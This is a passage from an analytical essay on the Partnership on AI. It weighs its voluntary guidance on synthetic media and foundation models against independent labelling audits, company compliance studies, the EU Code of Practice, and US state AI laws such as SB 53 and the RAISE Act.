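Finlay's later defence has focused on how voluntary guidance relates to law. In *Sharing AI Mistakes*, a 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, a host suggested that PAI was dealing mainly with companies likely to behave well anyway, and asked how it would reach the rest. Finlay answered that none of PAI's work "should stop appropriate regulation" and that regulation was a key part of accountability. She said PAI's role was to help organisations that want to act responsibly learn "what 'good' looks like", and to give civil society and academics a say in defining it. This aim is more modest than the one Lyons described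 in 2019 and easier to defend, but Finlay concedes much of the host's point by adopting it, since a company that doesn't want to behave well can ignore the advice.

She expressed similar views in a Politico interview that September, *Future in Five Questions* (2024). She praised the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI, and recommended a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology has never benefited society without other forces such as organised workers and regulation. An organisation meant to prevent regulation would be unlikely to choose a chief executive with these views. However, her support for regulation does not show how companies use PAI's name when they lobby, and the published interview did not cover PAI's funding or the charge of capture.

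Finlay has also stressed the range of organisations involved. In PAI's 2025 annual report she called it "a trusted source for industry and policy guidance and accountability", and in a 2026 announcement of five new partners she described a "remarkably diverse community". Pointing to diversity addresses the charge that PAI excludes people, but Ochigame and Access Now were participants who complained about what happened inside it.

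Some partners speak warmly of PAI. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, credited PAI's media project with helping his organisation and others prepare for malicious synthetic media, with attention to countries outside the Global North. Christina Colclough, then at the union federation UNI Global, praised PAI as an invaluable place to meet and learn; she joined its board in 2025. PAI chose these statements for its own publicity, but Gregory's is specific about what his group gained. The quotations in the 2025 report are less informative, because many come from organisations explaining why they had joined, and Access Now sounded just as hopeful when it joined.

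The Chinese search company Baidu also left in 2020. According to IndiaAI, Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. IndiaAI also noted the growing hostility between Washington and Chinese AI companies. Neither explanation concerns capture or ethics washing.

PAI's 2025 list of partners still includes the ACLU, Upturn, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, which have all publicly criticised technology companies or the use of algorithms. Their presence is modest evidence that serious critics can find PAI worthwhile, though a partner may stay for the contacts or to monitor the companies without thinking that it has much influence. The MIT Media Lab is also on the list, six years after Ito resigned as its director.

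## Whether companies follow its voluntary guidance, and the case for law

Access Now resigned partly because it had not seen PAI change its member companies. PAI has since published guidance specific enough to compare with what companies do. The best test is its guidance on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok endorsed this guidance, which includes advice to tell viewers when content is synthetic. In March 2026, their platforms labelled between 14% and 67% of the AI-generated items that a journalist posted on them.

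### What supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework agreed to

PAI launched *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, usually called the Synthetic Media Framework, in February 2023 after a year of drafting with more than 50 organisations. It covers companies that build the tools, people who create media with them, and platforms and publishers that distribute that media. PAI defines direct disclosure as something the audience sees or hears, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file, for instance as metadata recording how it was made. PAI asks builders to make "best efforts" to embed indirect disclosure, and asks distributors to disclose users' synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. The detection condition is generous to platforms, because a platform that never checks a file's metadata may detect nothing and so have nothing to disclose.

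Eighteen organisations support the Framework. According to Meedan, a technology nonprofit and supporter, the ten at launch included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and WITNESS, and Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Supporters agreed to join a "community of practice", attend one or two meetings in 2023 and contribute a case study every year. A company could do nearly all of this and still label very little, and PAI does not audit, certify or penalise supporters. PAI describes the Framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws", although constitutions are usually binding.

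All 18 supporters delivered a case study. Ten did so in March 2024 and five that November, and the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists a final round from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa. PAI's website has one study per supporter, so the yearly requirement was lighter in practice than the launch terms suggested.

Some of the studies describe real decisions. The Canadian broadcaster CBC explained why it chose not to use AI to hide a source's identity. According to Partnership on AI's summary of Adobe's study, the Framework guided the company as it built both kinds of disclosure into Firefly, its image generator. Of the studies in the collection, Adobe's comes closest to showing that PAI caused a change. But Adobe may well have done the same without PAI, because one of its executives was a driving force behind the main industry standard for disclosure metadata, which the Framework cites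 as an example.

In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew PAI's conclusions from all 18 cases. They grouped their recommendations under seven themes, including media literacy, consent and high-risk content, but did not score any supporter's compliance. They advised organisations to publish regular compliance reports, audit themselves and "consider third-party verification" where the stakes are high. They also wrote that policymakers "must consider" regulating synthetic media in elections through strict disclosure requirements.

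One theme was that companies should give context about a piece of media instead of a bare yes-or-no label. According to Partnership on AI (PAI)'s summary, Google had argued in its case study that such labels can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust. The advice may be right, but it also suits a platform that would rather not label everything. Both PAI and Google still recommend prominent labels where the risk is high.

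### Independent tests of labelling

For a label to appear on a post, the company whose tool made the image has to embed a signal in the file, the signal has to survive uploading, and the platform has to read it and show the label. One widely used signal is Content Credentials, tamper-resistant metadata that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

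In October 2025 the online publication Indicator reported on its test of whether five platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only AI videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55% of the posts.

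For Indicator's March 2026 article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on the same platforms.

| Platform | Does its owner support PAI's Framework? | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | About 50% |
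| TikTok | Yes | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Meta did not seem to be adding it to media from its meta.ai generator. Incompatible signals explain some of the failures. The press standards body IPTC noted in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta marks its images in a metadata field that the other platforms do not check. In 2025, The Washington Post ran a much smaller test of eight platforms, using one AI-generated video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

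These results count against the Framework, but they do not fully fit the charge of ethics washing. Companies did build labelling systems, and most of those systems improved between the two audits, but the companies oversold how well the systems worked. Support for the Framework also did not predict performance, since Pinterest tied for first without having signed anything. The Framework's own effect is unknown because five platforms are too few to show it and nobody ran a similar test before 2023.

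Claire Leibowicz, who runs PAI's work on synthetic media, responded by telling Indicator that the first audit "proves we need rigorous verification" and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". Her response is relevant to the charge of capture because it publicly criticized PAI's own backers, including Google and Meta. PAI itself has not taken on verification.

### Guidance for model developers and data workers

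PAI's 2023 *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends, among other practices, that after releasing a foundation model, companies publish regular transparency reports, share anonymised data on incidents and report environmental impacts.

Unusually for a body that relies on voluntary adoption, Partnership on AI (PAI) then checked whether companies were following its guidance. Its 2025 progress report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, covers 12 model providers as of November 2024. PAI broke four practices into 18 smaller processes and, for 17 of them, counted how many providers had adopted each one. It rated adoption "low" for one to three providers, "medium" for four to six and "high" for seven or more. Three processes had no adopters, eight were rated low, four medium and two high.

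Both "high" ratings went to fairly easy steps, disclosing that users can send feedback and disclosing funding or other resources for work on societal impacts. No provider systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. PAI found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as wanting user feedback to train their models. This finding damages the case for voluntary guidance, which is meant to get companies to do what they otherwise would not, and PAI deserves credit for publishing it. The report's best example of sharing usage data came from Anthropic, which is not on PAI's 2025 list of partners.

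The Partnership on AI's follow-up, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 providers. They now include Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek, according to the list in Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). PAI found that the leading providers had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models and moderate progress on the other three practices. The other providers had made limited progress in reporting incidents. The public still does not know how common serious incidents are.

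*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an independent measure, gives a less favorable picture. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and impact of models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The index added new indicators and companies that year, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive.

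OpenAI has used PAI's guidelines for data workers, the people who label and rate material for training AI. This is a better sign than an endorsement, because it concerns how a company treats people it depends on. But a company can use guidelines without following all of them, and outsiders would need records of pay, hours and complaints to tell whether workers were better off. PAI found in its 2026 report that providers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

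PAI often presents its reach as a success. Its 2025 annual report notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, cited PAI's progress report. A citation, a download or an endorsement shows that somebody found the work useful or wanted to be associated with it, but not that a company did anything differently. Where companies have changed, as with Firefly or the spread of labels, they also faced other pressures, including C2PA, competitors, journalists and approaching laws.

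### How companies kept another set of promises

A study of a different scheme gives some idea of what to expect from voluntary pledges, though it does not test PAI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments secured by the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

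The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Both are PAI partners. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, so some companies may have protected their weights well but withheld the details for security reasons. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Those six include some of the largest developers, so the gap may have little to do with membership.

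The companies did well on watermarking and recording where content came from, with the eight that made audio or visual models averaging 84%. In Indicator's audits the following year, however, platforms labelled only about a third of posts. Wang and colleagues gave credit for building and documenting such tools, whereas Indicator checked whether an ordinary user would see a label. Case studies like those PAI collects are closer to Wang and colleagues' evidence, and they can make a company look more compliant than its users would find it.

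The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges, and the evidence on PAI has the same gap. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, and PAI could ask its supporters to do the same.

### The arguments for voluntary guidance and for law

Defenders of voluntary guidance argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. They also argue that companies feel bound by standards they helped to write, and that guidance can later become law. Critics reply that voluntary guidance delays laws, or weakens them by giving legislators a mild text to copy. Ochigame makes a version of this argument, claiming that companies prefer either no rules or moderate ones.

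Some evidence suggests that companies follow standards they helped write. In the White House study, six of the eight companies with audio or visual models sat on C2PA's steering committee, and all six got full marks on provenance. Apple and Stability AI, which had no tie to C2PA, did not. But companies that already care about provenance are more likely to join, and Meta did not consistently add the coalition's metadata to its own images despite having a seat on the committee. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its second audit confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

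The argument that voluntary guidance can serve as a first draft of law is stronger. The White House pledges were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. When California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025, the office of Senator Wiener, who wrote it, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to developers' safety pledges in general rather than PAI's guidance.

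PAI's part in European law is easier to examine. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell general-purpose models, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which the EU approved in 2025 and which companies can follow to show compliance. PAI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how PAI joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts. PAI reported that the final text reflected most of its recommendations. It welcomed the requirement for outside evaluation of some models, and asked for more detailed rules on evaluation and for guidance on what companies should tell the public.

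Those positions would make the Code stricter, which counts against the charge that PAI dilutes law. PAI's claim to have influenced the Code is harder to assess. Independent experts wrote the drafts with about 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and many of those stakeholders probably wanted the same things. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that the third draft sharply cut what companies had to disclose publicly. PAI shared the concern but still warmly praised the final Code. The process also weakens the argument from technical capacity, since the Commission got the expertise it lacked from outsiders while keeping the underlying law binding.

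In its 2025 progress report, PAI went further and told policymakers they have a crucial role in "mandating" disclosure where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. It also urged them to commit by September 2025 to funding the monitoring of foundation models. Because this is PAI's own published advice, it is stronger evidence than Finlay's interviews that PAI is not trying to hold off regulation.

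### State laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, the main fight has been over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Google and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration for pre-emption in 2025, TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reports. OpenAI warned that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

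In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found in June that the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation of "onerous" state laws. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed a pre-emption clause in the draft Great American AI Act (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of which had become law or would override stronger state laws.

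PAI has said much less about AI legislation in the US than in Europe. In *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, its response to the administration's July 2025 plan, PAI criticised the lack of attention to some safety risks and called for independent checks on AI systems. It did not mention state laws or pre-emption, although two of its partners had lobbied for the plan to include pre-emption. PAI's list of formal policy submissions that month had eight to US federal bodies, one to the EU and none to a state legislature.

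PAI's response to the plan left out pre-emption, which mattered a great deal to its largest corporate partners. This resembles its silence on facial recognition policy in 2020 and is weak evidence for the same charge. PAI may have taken a position elsewhere, and a small nonprofit has reason to concentrate on national and European rules. Partners such as the ACLU and the AI Now Institute would also probably disagree with OpenAI on pre-emption.

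California's SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened developer registration and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

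| | PAI's model guidance | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nobody | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties on those with revenue of $500 million or more | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Incidents | Share anonymised data with joint tracking projects | Report critical ones to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report critical ones within 72 hours |
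| Penalty | None | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists developers' duties under SB 53, including publishing a safety framework, updating it every year and releasing a transparency report before each new frontier model. The contrast between voluntary guidance and law is clearest for incident reporting. PAI has recommended sharing incident data since 2023, but in 2024 it found no provider that systematically reported incidents to a third party. California now requires developers to report the most serious ones.

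But the laws are narrower than PAI's guidance. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) describes as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. PAI's recommendations also cover labour, the environment and lesser harms to users. PAI complained in its 2026 report that recent legislation increasingly has companies disclose information privately, where the public cannot use it.

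Laws also need enforcing. By August 2026, companies that offer AI generators were legally required to provide tools for detecting their output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that journalists looked for such tools at 13 companies and found none at seven. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image from its own company's generator.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out another weakness in SB 53. The law sets no minimum standard for a company's safety commitments, and a company can drop one by publishing a new policy. In this respect, SB 53 leaves developers almost as free as PAI does. But while a commitment is in force, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks it.
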